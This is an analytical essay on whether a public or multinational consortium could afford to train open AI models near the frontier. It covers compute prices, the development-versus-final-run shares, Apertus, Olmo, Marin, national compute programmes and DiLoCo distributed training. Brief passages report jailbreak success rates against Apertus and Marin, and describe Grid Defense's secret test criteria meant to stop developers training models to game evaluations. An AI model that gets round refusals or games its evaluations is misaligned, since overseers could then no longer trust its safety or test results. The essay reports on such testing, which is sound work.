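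Newer chips don't necessarily save money. An hour on Nvidia's B300 cost $7.19 in late November 2026, up from $4.55 a year earlier, according to an index in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. At that price, a B300 has to do at least 2.6 times as much work per hour as an H100 at $2.74 to be cheaper per operation. Rents can also change in the middle of a project. According to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026), Nvidia told investors that customers renewing multiyear rentals of its Hopper chips, which include the H100, had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate. A consortium could fix the price with a longer contract, but it would then have to keep paying for old chips after much better ones became available.

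### What the final run leaves out

Even at current prices, the formula gives a lower bound, because it covers only one successful training run. Members would also pay for staff, data, experiments and failed runs. Staff is probably the smallest of these expenses. A team of 200, which is within The ATOM Project's range, would cost $100 million a year at an illustrative average of $500,000 per person. Most training text is public, but Abecassis and colleagues point out that the most expensive data comes from experts who label and annotate examples, and that private companies usually own it.

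Ai2 has published unusually detailed records of how much computing its experiments use. *Olmo 3* (2025), its technical report on a family of fully open models, says that the model with 32 billion weights took about 56 days on 1,024 H100s, or 1.4 million GPU-hours. Post-training took about nine of those days because the team had to run each stage several times to find good settings. It ended with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The final runs of this stage lasted about five days, at least one of which was lost to instability.

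The 56 days don't include most of the work. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) counts 8.34 million GPU-hours for the whole project, which also produced models with 7 billion weights. Final runs took 1.49 million of those hours, and the other 82% went to development, such as tests of data mixtures, searches for settings, and failed runs. Development took 68.5% of the hours in pre-training and more than 91% in every stage of post-training. The total doesn't include another 4.9 million GPU-hours, on slower chips, that Ai2 used to generate synthetic training data.

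An earlier study by Morrison's group found a share of about 50% for models with a simpler training process. Each new training stage needs its own experiments, so the share may keep growing. Reinforcement learning also makes 40% utilisation hard to reach. At Ai2, the chips that updated the weights sat idle about three quarters of the time while other chips generated the model's long trial answers.

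Companies with much larger budgets show a similar pattern. Denain and Wu estimated how much of three companies' spending on research and development compute went to the final training runs of the models they released. The share was 9.6% at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on this compute in 2024, while the two Chinese companies spent $216 million and $141 million over twelve months.

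The Chinese totals come from stock-market filings, so they are fairly reliable. OpenAI's come from investor documents that journalists saw, which included projections for the last quarter of the year. Epoch AI also had to guess how OpenAI spread its research costs over several years. The final-run costs are estimates for all three companies. The percentages are shares of spending, and they understate the final runs' share of the operations performed because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs.

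If a consortium's final training run cost $0.95 billion and it split its compute spending between that run and other work as MiniMax did, it would need about $4.2 billion for compute. With OpenAI's split, it would need $9.9 billion. These totals are rough because the companies were developing several products at once, and a consortium might build only one. A developer following others should also be able to skip experiments they have already done. MiniMax spent a larger share on its final run than OpenAI did, which fits that idea, but Z.ai's share doesn't fit it, so Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

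In *How open model ecosystems compound*, Lambert (2026) uses the figures from Ai2 and Epoch AI to argue for sharing. If about 80% of the compute goes to research, companies that learn from one another can avoid paying for the same experiments twice. He thinks Chinese companies already do this through detailed technical reports, and that doing so will help them continue for longer than outsiders expect.

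When experiments use most of the compute, companies save more by pooling research than by pooling a single training run. Suppose ten companies each spend 80% of their compute budget on experiments and 20% on a final run. If they share only the run, each saves 18% of its budget. If they share the experiments too, each saves 90%. The Chinese developers Lambert cites get some of the savings from shared research without a consortium, and each still trains its own model. He explains that building the best model requires fitting together a company's own hardware, data and software while all of them change quickly, which makes it hard for everyone to build on one shared model. He still considers a consortium more efficient, and possibly the only affordable way to keep open models near the frontier.

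### A fixed budget over five years

The compute used for the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Suppose a consortium has a fixed annual budget that is just enough to pay for the final training run of one leading model in the first year.

| Year | Size of the leading run (FLOP) | Share the budget buys if the price per operation stays the same | Share it buys if the cost of the run grows 2.4-fold a year |
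|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 20% | 42% |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10²⁸ | 4% | 17% |
| 4 | 6.25 × 10²⁸ | 0.8% | 7% |
| 5 | 3.1 × 10²⁹ | 0.16% | 3% |

The last column uses the Oxford memo's growth rate, which is based on spending between 2016 and 2024. For both growth rates to hold, a dollar has to buy about twice as much computation every year. Recent rental prices make that look optimistic. A run five times the size of the example would cost $4.8 billion on H100s at $2.74 an hour, while the memo projects $1.1 billion for the leading run of 2026. Even at the memo's rate, keeping up for five years would cost 56 times the first year's payment, and the fixed budget would provide only five times that payment.

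The largest training runs don't always produce the best models. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, but GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding. Epoch AI attributes this to new methods that made post-training much more effective. Until then, most language models had used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. With the new methods, a developer could get the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute, though this estimate is rough and varies from test to test.

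In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, whereas fivefold growth a year would have meant 56 times as much. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth did use more than three times as much as GPT-4, but it didn't clearly beat its competitors. A consortium with a fixed budget could therefore stay much closer to the best models than the table suggests, as long as new methods kept appearing and it could learn them quickly.

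But total spending rose. OpenAI's compute budget for research and development grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, because the new methods needed so many experiments. Epoch AI also expected the savings to run out within about a year, once post-training made up a large part of the total, and predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has since committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 total. That includes running models for customers, which a consortium could leave to others.

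### What the bridge powers could pool

Abecassis and colleagues argue that their bridge powers already have, or will soon have, enough computing for a frontier model. They list machines that exist or that governments have planned, but don't add up how much the members could pool. They conclude that this capacity is "likely" to be enough over the next few years, although keeping up would probably take significantly more investment.

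Their chart shows a total of 79,000 H100 equivalents in the G7 countries other than the United States. Together, these could finish the example run in about six months. However, the chart doesn't separate public machines from private ones, and the owners presumably already use them. If the owners lent a quarter of the chips, the run would take two years. Jupiter alone would need 20 months. The chart covers only a sample, so the real total is higher, but a consortium can't assume it will get the uncounted chips.

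Experiments would leave less of the pool for final training runs. In a year without interruptions, 79,000 H100s supply 692 million GPU-hours. If the consortium divided these between experiments and final runs as Ai2 did, about 123 million would be left for final runs, a third of what the example requires. The whole pool is about as large as the single cluster that Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used for GPT-4.5 in 2024.

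The plan depends much more on the five European gigafactories. If each had 100,000 chips as fast as H100s, the five together could finish the example run in 29 days. But the example is a 2025 model, and the memo expects these sites to be ready by 2027. If training runs grow fivefold a year, a leading run in 2027 would be 25 times larger and would take all five sites two years. With chips three times as fast, the run would take eight months and leave no computing for experiments. The memo also assumes that American companies will be allowed to keep selling these countries advanced chips.

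Competitors' computing capacity is growing faster than these plans. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100 equivalents of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is 25 times the memo's total for the six countries, and four times the capacity of the five gigafactories if each of their chips is as fast as an H100. The memo cites more than €20 billion in EU commitments for the European machines and projects that one leading cluster will cost $20.6 billion in 2028. The memo's plan therefore seems feasible for a model on the scale of 2025's largest, but the members would need several times more computing than the memo lists to match the largest training runs of 2027 or 2028.

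Abecassis and colleagues partly accept this and say the partnership could begin by renting, but they warn that renting from foreign owners would create much the same dependence as buying foreign models. A government that wants independence from American suppliers can't rent for long without losing some of its reason for joining. Companies without that concern could rent from the start.

### Cheaper estimates

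The ATOM Project's 10,000 GPUs are a tenth of the cluster in the example. If they were H100s, the example run would take almost four years. The campaign wanted smaller runs, for models with 100 billion to more than 600 billion weights in a "mixture of experts" design. This design uses only some of the weights to process each piece of text, so it needs fewer operations.

Renting 10,000 H100s at $2.74 an hour each costs about $240 million a year. This is a more useful budget than the price of one final training run because it also covers experiments. But it pays for only one of the several laboratories that the campaign wants. It is also the "entry point" for the open models of 2025, and the campaign doesn't say how fast the number should grow.

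The $5 million figure for DeepSeek's V3 can be correct and still be a poor guide to the cost of building a lab like DeepSeek. At $2 an hour, $5 million buys 2.5 million GPU-hours. With a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second and 40% utilisation, those hours supply 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, about 140 times fewer than the example, so $5 million is plausible for a training run of that size. If final runs made up the same share of DeepSeek's compute spending as at the companies Denain and Wu studied, its full compute bill would be $22 million to $52 million, not including staff and data.

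The filings from Z.ai and MiniMax are better evidence of what a capable Chinese developer spends. They report $216 million and $141 million respectively for a year of research and development, including failed experiments, although Z.ai's figure excludes spending on hardware it owns. These sums are about 43 and 28 times the $5 million quoted for V3, but each is at most a twenty-third of what OpenAI spent in 2024. Both companies therefore developed models cheaply, though not as cheaply as the widely quoted $5 million suggests.

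Some of the savings depend on other companies having spent more. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's claim that MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude to imitate it. A consortium could learn from published research and from open models whose licences allow it, but one funded by governments or large companies probably couldn't copy a closed model against its owner's terms, and would then have to spend more than a company that did.

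### How near is "near the frontier"?

Whether a consortium needs $200 million or $10 billion depends on how far behind the best closed model it is willing to be. Open-weight models trailed closed ones by about four months in 2026 on Epoch AI's measure, a figure that also appears in Mozilla's report. The Oxford memo lists a lag of more than six months in its table of strategies, but later says that some open models nearly match closed ones in certain capabilities after only three months. Epoch AI, writing about open models small enough to run on a personal computer, also expected frontier capabilities to be widely available in less than a year. These estimates don't necessarily conflict, because a model can catch up on some kinds of tasks well before others.

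A lag in time can be converted into a rough amount of compute. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, matching the scale of the frontier four months ago takes 58% of the leader's compute, and matching that of a year ago takes 20%. However, Z.ai and MiniMax release open-weight models on a few percent of OpenAI's budget, so a developer can evidently compete with far less than 58%. A consortium that promises only a large training run could spend billions and still release a model worse than a free Chinese one. If it promises a model "near the frontier", it should therefore name the tests it means and the longest acceptable delay.

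The four-month lag also weakens the usual argument for a consortium. People who only need a capable model to download already have several to choose from, and another one four months behind the frontier adds little. The consortium could instead aim for the frontier, but that requires the largest budgets in this section. It could also keep a trained team and a reserved cluster ready in case companies stop releasing weights, which would cost less than trying to match their models every year.

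A consortium's more distinctive contribution would be to publish the kinds of information that companies keep private, such as data, code and failed experiments. Lambert says that no truly open recipe exists for large-scale reinforcement learning on mixture-of-experts models. The ATOM Project notes that researchers have done much of their reinforcement learning work with Alibaba's Qwen models, although American researchers do not fully know how Alibaba made them. In Ai2's project, development took more than four times as many GPU-hours as the final runs, so other developers could save a great deal of computing time by not repeating those experiments. Closed companies could read the results too, but Lambert expects them to benefit less because they are usually some months ahead.

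## What has been trained and shared on public and pooled computers

By the time Lockwood proposed his test in 2024, a government-funded supercomputer had already trained a model with 176 billion weights to completion. BigScience, a collaboration of hundreds of researchers, trained the model on the French machine Jean Zay in three and a half months, according to the project's paper, *BLOOM* (2022). Lockwood wanted a trillion weights, but the amount of training text matters just as much. Engineers count it in tokens, which are the words and pieces of words into which a program splits text before training. The usual estimate is:

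training FLOP ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

For each token, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction. Working out how to correct the weights takes about four more operations. (For a mixture-of-experts model, only the weights in use count.)

Training BLOOM on about 366 billion tokens took roughly 3.9 × 10²³ operations on 384 Nvidia A100 chips. Google's PaLM, announced three months earlier, had 540 billion weights and was trained on 780 billion tokens, which took about 6.5 times as many operations. The BigScience researchers described BLOOM's results as competitive, especially after further training on a mixture of tasks. They released the weights under a licence that forbids some harmful uses. BigScience was a research workshop that lasted about a year and left no permanent team to train a successor.

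### Apertus

Switzerland trained a much better model three years later. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes two fully open models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. About a hundred people built them, most of whom worked at the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich or at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The centre runs Alps, one of the world's ten fastest supercomputers, which has 10,752 Nvidia GH200s. Each combines an ordinary processor with a GPU of the same generation as the H100.

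The team trained the larger model on 15 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 of the GPUs. The formula gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, and the team's more detailed count gives 6.74 × 10²⁴. The example run in the cost calculations, at 5 × 10²⁶ operations, is almost 80 times the formula's estimate.

The main run used about 6 million GPU-hours, at 31% of an H100's peak speed. That is near the top of the range that Denain and Wu assumed for Chinese developers. But the 6 million excludes time lost to early performance problems, failures and downtime. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that training the model again, with everything already working, would take about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, or 8.8 million GPU-hours at an average of 21% of peak speed. A consortium that had budgeted for 40% of peak speed would run out of hours with the model just over half trained. At the H100's October 2026 price of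 $2.74 an hour, the 8.8 million hours would cost about $24 million.

In the early runs, slow file storage and a fault in an Nvidia driver made the training speed fluctuate, and a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, crashed some of the computers. The engineers moved the data to faster storage, switched off the faulty driver feature and patched the kernel. They still planned for a failure every few hours, so they saved a checkpoint every 250 training steps, or about every 24 minutes at full speed. By the end, the 4,096 GPUs did about 80% of the work they would have done if adding GPUs did not reduce efficiency.

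The computing centre also had to run the machine differently. It created a separate queue for the large job, kept spare computers ready and let each job run for up to 48 hours. It could postpone updates on the computers doing the training while updating those other scientists used. Hernández-Cano and colleagues call this flexibility unusual for a supercomputer. A consortium that relied on donated time would need the same concessions from the operator of every machine it used.

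Even all of Alps is small by the standards of the largest companies. If a run the size of the example used GPU-hours as efficiently as Apertus did, it would occupy all 10,752 GPUs for almost five years, not counting time lost to failures.

### How good was it?

The team released the weights, code, checkpoints and test suite, along with scripts for rebuilding the training data, under permissive licences. It used only openly available text and respected robots.txt, the file where a website's owner lists pages that automated programs should leave alone. If an owner had opted out by January 2025, the team also excluded pages that others had collected from the site years earlier. This is close to the open corpus that Recht wants, and it shows that a large model can learn from text whose owners had a chance to refuse.

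Before post-training, the team tested its models against others, with these results (percentages, higher is better):

| Model | General language, average of six tests | MMLU, school and university subjects | INCLUDE, regional knowledge in 44 languages | Questions about Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 65.8 | 61.6 | 54.8 | 62.1 |
| Apertus 70B | 67.5 | 65.2 | 57.0 | 60.2 |
| Olmo 2 32B | 67.7 | 71.9 | 50.6 | 62.4 |
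| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3 | 75.9 | 64.1 | 68.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 69.8 | 83.3 | 69.7 | 72.7 |

Llama is the most useful comparison for Apertus. More than a year earlier, Meta trained a model with the same number of weights on about the same number of tokens, and it scored almost 11 points higher on MMLU. Both runs needed about the same number of operations, so compute can't explain the difference. Apertus was trained on text in 1,811 languages, and about 40% of that text was not in English, which probably lowered its scores on tests in English. Removing text at its owners' request may have lowered them further, and Meta had also trained several generations of models before this one. The tests don't show how much each of these mattered.

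The emphasis on languages did help on some tests. Apertus 70B had the highest score of any model tested on XCOPA, which tests common-sense reasoning in several languages, and it beat Olmo 2 on INCLUDE. The results on Swiss questions are harder to explain, because the 70-billion-weight model did worse than all three competitors and even its own smaller version. The team calls Apertus the "leading fully open LLM today". That seems fair for multilingual work, but Olmo 2 has higher average scores in general language and factual knowledge, with less than half as many weights.

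A public project also has to decide how its model should behave. The Apertus team wrote a charter of eleven principles based on Swiss constitutional values, such as neutrality and consensus, and asked 163 Swiss residents whether chatbots should follow them. On average, 97% of those who gave an opinion agreed. The survey is a weak test, because few people would object to principles such as respectful communication or preventing harm. Disagreement is more likely when two principles conflict. The team then used Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to score how well possible answers followed the charter, and trained Apertus to prefer the better ones. Apertus's behavior therefore depends partly on how a Chinese company's model applied Swiss values.

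The team also ran its own safety checks before the release, including questions about weapons. It found room for improvement but nothing it thought justified a delay.

### Olmo, Marin and the European projects

Ai2's *Olmo 3* is smaller than Apertus. Its largest model has 32 billion weights and learned from about 5.5 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, about a sixth of what Apertus took. Ai2 reported that the version trained for step-by-step reasoning came close to the performance of Alibaba's Qwen3 model of the same size, which had learned from about six times as many tokens. So a non-profit team can make good use of a small budget. But Ai2 rents commercial computers, so its success is only weak evidence about public machines.

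Ai2 now has steadier funding than most open projects. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is giving $75 million and Nvidia $77 million in money and equipment to a five-year programme called OMAI, according to Peddie's *Allen Institute to lead $152 million NSF open AI model program*. Ai2 will use most of the funding for computing and will release the models with their weights, training data and code. Unlike Olmo, these models will learn mainly from scientific data and papers and will handle images as well as text. Researchers at four universities will take part. Ai2 expects the first major model about 18 months into the programme.

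If Ai2 spent the whole $152 million on H100s at $2.74 an hour, it would get about 55 million GPU-hours, a sixth of what the example run needs. Over five years, that is 11 million a year, enough for one project a year on the scale of *Olmo 3* with some left over. Newer chips may provide more computing for the same money. The programme can support a series of good research models, but its budget doesn't grow as frontier models need more computing. It also depends on Nvidia for half its value, just as the Nemotron Coalition depends on Nvidia for computing.

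Scientists will have to pay for running the models too. Peddie cites a study by Nous Research, which develops open models, in which open-weight models used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones to do the same work, and up to 10 times as many for simple questions. The extra tokens could offset part of the saving from using a free model.

Percy Liang's Marin project trained its first substantial model on TPUs that Google lent through a programme for researchers. The model has 8 billion weights and was trained on 12.7 trillion tokens, using 6.1 × 10²³ operations. Marin reported that the model beat Meta's Llama 3.1 model of the same size on 14 of 19 tests. The project publishes its plans before each experiment and records the experiments that fail. If most of other developers' savings come from not repeating experiments, these records may be worth more to them than the weights.

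Marin's model also did well in one of the safety tests that Hernández-Cano and colleagues ran on several models. Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, worked 5% of the time on Marin's model and 36% of the time on Apertus 70B. The gap may overstate Marin's advantage, because a small model can look safe in such a test just because it can't do what the prompt asks.

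Several European groups have trained models on public supercomputers. EuroLLM, for example, has 9 billion weights and learned from about 4 trillion tokens on MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona. In the Apertus team's tests, it scored 55% on MMLU, compared with 63.4% for the similar-sized Llama 3.1. Poro, a Finnish model with 34 billion weights, scored 44.3%. (Guessing gives 25%.)

OpenEuroLLM is a separate and larger project, despite its name. Twenty universities, research institutes, computing centres and companies began it in February 2025, with €37.4 million over three years, to build fully open models for all the official languages of the EU. It relies mainly on time allocated on EuroHPC machines, the supercomputers that the EU owns jointly with member states. The partners therefore have to compete with other users for computer time as well as win funding. So far, the project shows more about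 how Europe organises such work than about how large a model Europe can train.

| Model | Computers | Weights | Tokens | Training FLOP | How many times larger the example run is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | Jean Zay, 384 A100s | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | 3.9 × 10²³ | 1,300 |
| EuroLLM 9B (2024) | MareNostrum 5 | 9 billion | 4 trillion | 2.2 × 10²³ | 2,300 |
| Marin 8B (2025) | Google TPUs | 8 billion | 12.7 trillion | 6.1 × 10²³ | 820 |
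| Olmo 3 32B (2025) | 1,024 rented H100s | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 470 |
| Apertus 70B (2025) | Alps, up to 4,096 GH200s | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 79 |

Public training runs have grown quickly, though more slowly than the largest private ones. Apertus took 16 times as many operations to train as BLOOM did about three years earlier. That is about 2.5-fold growth a year, half the rate that Epoch AI gives for the largest runs. In 2022, PaLM took 6.5 times as many operations as BLOOM. When the Swiss team released Apertus in September 2025, the largest run that Epoch AI had estimated took almost 80 times as many as Apertus. A consortium whose runs kept growing 2.5-fold a year would fall further behind each year, though two models aren't much of a trend, and a new government could decide to spend far more.

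### Who gets time on shared machines

The NSF launched the pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024. According to MeriTalk, the pilot has supported more than 800 research projects. Researchers and teachers apply for computing, data, models or training supplied by federal agencies and more than 25 private partners. The programme selects among the applications, and each supplier decides what to contribute.

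In September 2026, the NSF announced an operations center to turn the NAIRR pilot into a lasting program. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, and the two will run the national portal, coordinate suppliers and help users. A consortium would also need people to do this work, since someone has to make different machines work with the same accounts and software. But the center's announced duties don't include choosing a model for the country to train or setting aside machines for one large run. NAIRR also has no permanent legal status, although a bipartisan group of senators reintroduced a bill this year that would grant it. Congress could lose interest in the program even after the center has hired staff and signed contracts for several years.

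The EU's AI Factories offer companies and researchers time on EuroHPC supercomputers, along with technical support. Applicants can request anything from a short trial to a large allocation, and EuroHPC or the host decides. For companies, the large category starts at 50,000 GPU-hours. The EU has sometimes made exceptions for large runs. In 2024, it gave four start-ups 8 million GPU-hours to share for training language models. That was more than the main Apertus run used, although some of the hours were on slower chips. To match the example, the EU would have to give one project more than 40 times as much.

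The planned gigafactories would have enough chips for this, but the public and private investors who are supposed to build them together will want paying customers. A government that helps pay for one could require it to reserve several months for a shared model. Adding this condition before signing the contract would be much easier than asking for the time afterward.

The US government's Genesis Mission has attracted far larger promises. The Energy Department set up the Genesis Mission Consortium in February 2026, and more than a dozen agencies have joined the mission, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*. The consortium brings agencies and companies together in working groups to pool expertise, but no announced rule lets them combine all the compute credits to train one model.

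The Vanguard USA reports that OpenAI promised $200 million of the $2.4 billion, the most after Nvidia and AMD. Anthropic and Google each promised $150 million, while Emerald AI and AMP each promised $100 million. The smallest pledges, of $50 million apiece, came from Micron, Crusoe, Armada and Amazon Web Services. The White House fact sheet doesn't divide the credits among the agencies or explain how the companies calculated their dollar values. It also gives no delivery period, so the annual value of the credits is unclear.

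The Genesis platform should be useful mainly because it gives more people easier access to computers that already exist. Inder Monga, who helps lead its American Science Cloud, explains in EIN Presswire's *How the Genesis Mission’s American Science Cloud Advances Innovation* that the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories and 28 research facilities share a fast network but have dozens of login systems. The cloud gives scientists a common login identity and connects them to data, supercomputers, commercial clouds and frontier models.

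Research teams have also received grants through the mission. Wilkinson reports a $293 million funding call that required large teams to have private partners, and 278 awards to teams in the summer of 2026. If the awards used all of the money, they averaged about $1 million each, enough to rent 44 H100s for a year.

The White House announced the Southeast Regional SI Computing Consortium on the same day as the pledges. (SI is short for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI.) *UK partners with regional universities in super intelligence computing consortium* (Gregory, 2026) reports that the 15 founding universities, in ten states, plan to build and share large computers for research. The president of the University of Kentucky (the "UK" in the title) says the members have already invested a combined $1 billion in AI. They each spent that money before joining, so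 it isn't a new fund that the consortium controls. The announcement doesn't name a governing body or explain how the members will divide time on a shared machine. An existing group of universities might agree on one large run more easily than countries could, but these 15 haven't said they want to.

### Renting from a compute grid

AMP wants to pool computing by renting capacity from several cloud providers, rather than owning data centres or GPUs directly, and letting research teams draw on it when they need it, according to Sources' *The 'AI Coachella' prof's plan for the data center backlash*. Anjney Midha, AMP's founder, compares it to PJM, which runs the electricity grid across several eastern American states. Companies in which AMP invests pay for computing at cost, and AMP sells the rest at what Midha calls a modest profit.

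AMP claims that 30% to 40% of the computing capacity at independent AI companies sits idle, though its business depends on that figure. If the claim is right, a pool could help a lot, because one team could use the chips while another prepared its next experiment. The benefit would be smaller if most teams wanted to train at the same time.

National Compute, a related company that Midha co-founded, plans to give the Genesis Mission $100 million in computing credits, according to Antena 3's *O companie nouă donează Casei Albe 100 de milioane de dolari*, citing Politico. This is presumably the same $100 million that the White House lists under AMP. It would buy about 36 million H100-hours at $2.74 each, enough for six runs like the main Apertus one, or a tenth of the example.

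National Compute plans to let researchers, companies and government agencies buy computing as needed, reserve larger amounts for big projects or connect their own machines. The capacity would come from laboratories and cloud providers with Nvidia, AMD or Google chips. The company wants 2 gigawatts by 2030 and has allocated 750 megawatts so far, according to Antena 3. An H100 uses about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, so 750 megawatts would run half a million of them, enough to finish the example run in about a month.

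Most of the 750 megawatts may be capacity that suppliers have promised or are still building. In May, Midha said that AMP had thousands of chips running, which would use 15 megawatts at most, and expected several hundred megawatts by the end of the year.

National Compute comes closest of these programmes to having a rule for a very large training run, because customers can reserve large amounts of compute. But the comparison with electricity fails at that scale, because a house can take power from any plant on the grid, whereas the chips in a large run need fast links to one another.

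A private company that runs a grid may also serve some customers before others. AMP has reasons to favour the companies it invests in, and it already offers them better prices. American regulators require electricity grid operators to treat power producers fairly, but no comparable rule applies to computing. A public consortium that rented from such a grid would want guaranteed dates and prices in its contract.

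### Grid Defense

National Compute has also announced Grid Defense, which would use the grid to test AI models before government agencies adopt them. The Russian technology site iXBT describes it in *OpenAI, Anthropic и AMD вложат более $1 млрд в научную программу Трампа*. An AI agent called Marshall would run the tests and pass the results to researchers anonymously. Each agency would have its own confidential criteria, so that developers couldn't train their models to give the expected answers. The AI companies would still decide whether to deploy their models. People with government, military or university email addresses could apply for access, and each would receive $100 in computing credits.

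So far, the product has only been announced. The article mentions no completed test, no agency that has written its criteria and no company that has agreed to submit a model. Its account is second-hand, so the actual details may differ.

The idea addresses a weakness of public tests, since models may have seen the questions in training. An agency also knows what it needs better than a general-purpose test writer does. For example, a tax authority could use unpublished cases to test whether a model invents deductions.

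Keeping the criteria secret from the developer may be difficult, though. If Marshall sends the questions to a closed model through an ordinary API, they reach the developer's computers, and the developer could study them before the next test. Running the model on the grid would avoid this, but the developer would have to trust National Compute with its weights. This would make pooled computing directly useful for testing, because neither side would have to give its secrets to the other. The published description doesn't specify whether Grid Defense would work this way.

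Secrecy also makes the tests harder to check, because nobody outside the agency can tell whether a model passed a demanding test or an easy one without reading the criteria. It's also unclear whether the anonymous results would omit the agency's name, which would protect the test, or the model's, which would make the results nearly useless to other buyers. By Brundage and colleagues' definitions, Grid Defense sounds more like an evaluation than an audit, because other people would have few grounds for relying on its conclusions.

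The $100 credit wouldn't last long either. Loading a model with a trillion weights takes at least thirteen H100s, which together cost about $36 an hour at the October price, so the credit would run out in less than three hours. That may be enough to try the service, but an agency would need a budget to test a large model properly.

### Could these teams train something much larger?

Apertus is a partial counterexample to Lockwood's objection about staff. A public computing centre and two universities kept thousands of chips working together for months and solved the kind of engineering problems he thought governments would struggle with, without having to pay anyone more than a president earns. But many of the staff were university researchers who could publish what they learned. A consortium that had to deliver a new model every year, with less time for research, might find such people harder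 to keep.

A larger run would also create problems that the Swiss team didn't face. Suppose something fails every three hours on 4,096 chips, and failures rise in proportion to the number of chips. On 100,000 chips, something would fail about every seven minutes, and a team that saved its work only every 24 minutes would hardly make progress. Private companies deal with this mostly by saving more often and replacing broken parts without stopping the whole run. A public team could presumably learn to do the same, but its experience with 4,096 chips doesn't prove that it would learn quickly.

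Post-training is probably a bigger gap. The open projects have trained models to follow instructions and reason step by step, but with far smaller reinforcement learning budgets than the leading companies. Apertus doesn't provide much evidence about whether a public team could do post-training well. Low scores on older tests don't prove that public teams are bad at it either, since none of them had close to a leading company's compute.

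Some supporters of public AI wouldn't count the gap as a failure. The OECD site's essay *Public AI* argues that governments should build alternatives that serve public needs rather than compete with commercial systems. By that standard, a model that respects website owners' wishes and learns from 1,811 languages is a success. But the essay also calls for a "capstone" model, and the difference in scale matters a great deal for that goal.

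A consortium could get much closer by combining existing machines. Alps, in Switzerland, and Jupiter, in Germany, together have almost 35,000 GPUs. At 40% utilisation, they could finish the example run in about fourteen months, if their owners stopped using them for anything else and if the two machines could train one model together at full speed across that distance.

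## Experiments in training one model at several sites

Alps and Jupiter are each large enough to hold a copy of a model the size of Apertus. The simplest way to combine them would be data-parallel training, the usual way of dividing work among chips, with a full copy of the model at each site. Pluralis Research's *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* divides each training step into three parts. First, each site uses its own text to calculate a gradient, a list of numbers showing how a small change in each weight would affect the error. The sites then average their gradients. Finally, each site uses the average to adjust its weights, so the copies stay identical. No site can begin the next step until the averaging is finished.

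This works well inside a data centre, where computers exchange tens of gigabytes a second. Internet connections often carry only hundreds of megabits a second, about a thousand times less, according to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*.

### How long the chips wait

Suppose two sites train a model with 70 billion weights over a link that carries 10 gigabits a second. At 2 bytes per weight, each exchange is 140 gigabytes, or 1,120 gigabits, and takes 112 seconds. The share of time the chips sit idle is:

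idle share = exchange time ÷ (exchange time + steps between exchanges × time per step)

If each step takes 10 seconds and the sites exchange gradients after every one, the chips are idle 92% of the time. If they exchange once every 500 steps, the chips work for 5,000 seconds and wait for 112, so they are idle only about 2% of the time. (Ten seconds is a reasonable figure. Apertus 70B took about six.)

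The example leaves out that the usual averaging method sends about twice the model's size over each site's link, which would raise the 2% figure to 4%. A larger model, with a trillion weights, would take 27 minutes per exchange and leave the chips idle 24% of the time, even with 500 steps between exchanges. The example also assumes that the sites are equally fast, that nothing fails and that no other traffic uses the link. But engineers can reduce the idle time by compressing the exchange or sending it while the chips keep working.

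The biggest omission is quality. Exchanging every 500 steps saves a lot of time, but the resulting model may be worse.

### Many local steps, then one exchange

In *DiLoCo*, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind proposed a method for groups of chips with poor connections between them. Each round has five steps:

1. Every site starts with the same weights, θ.
2. Site r trains its copy on its own text for many steps, without contacting the others, and ends with the weights θᵣ.
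3. It calculates how far its copy has moved: Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ.
4. The sites average these differences to get Δ.
5. They all update the shared weights to θ − αΔ, where α controls the size of the update, and begin the next round.

If α is 1, the new shared weights are the average of the sites' copies. DiLoCo also uses momentum, which adds part of the previous rounds' movement to the new update. Changes that the sites make in the same direction round after round therefore build up, while conflicting changes tend to cancel.

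The copies can drift apart because each site trains its copy on its own text. If two good models have moved too far in different directions, their average can be worse than either. Taking more local steps saves more communication but gives the copies longer to drift.

In the original experiments, training on eight groups of chips matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less, but the models were small. Prime Intellect, a company that develops distributed training, repeated the method in 2024 with models up to three times as large. It trained one across three countries on two continents and kept the chips busy 90% to 95% of the time. In its largest test, a model with 1.1 billion weights needed about 20% more compute to match one trained in a single cluster.

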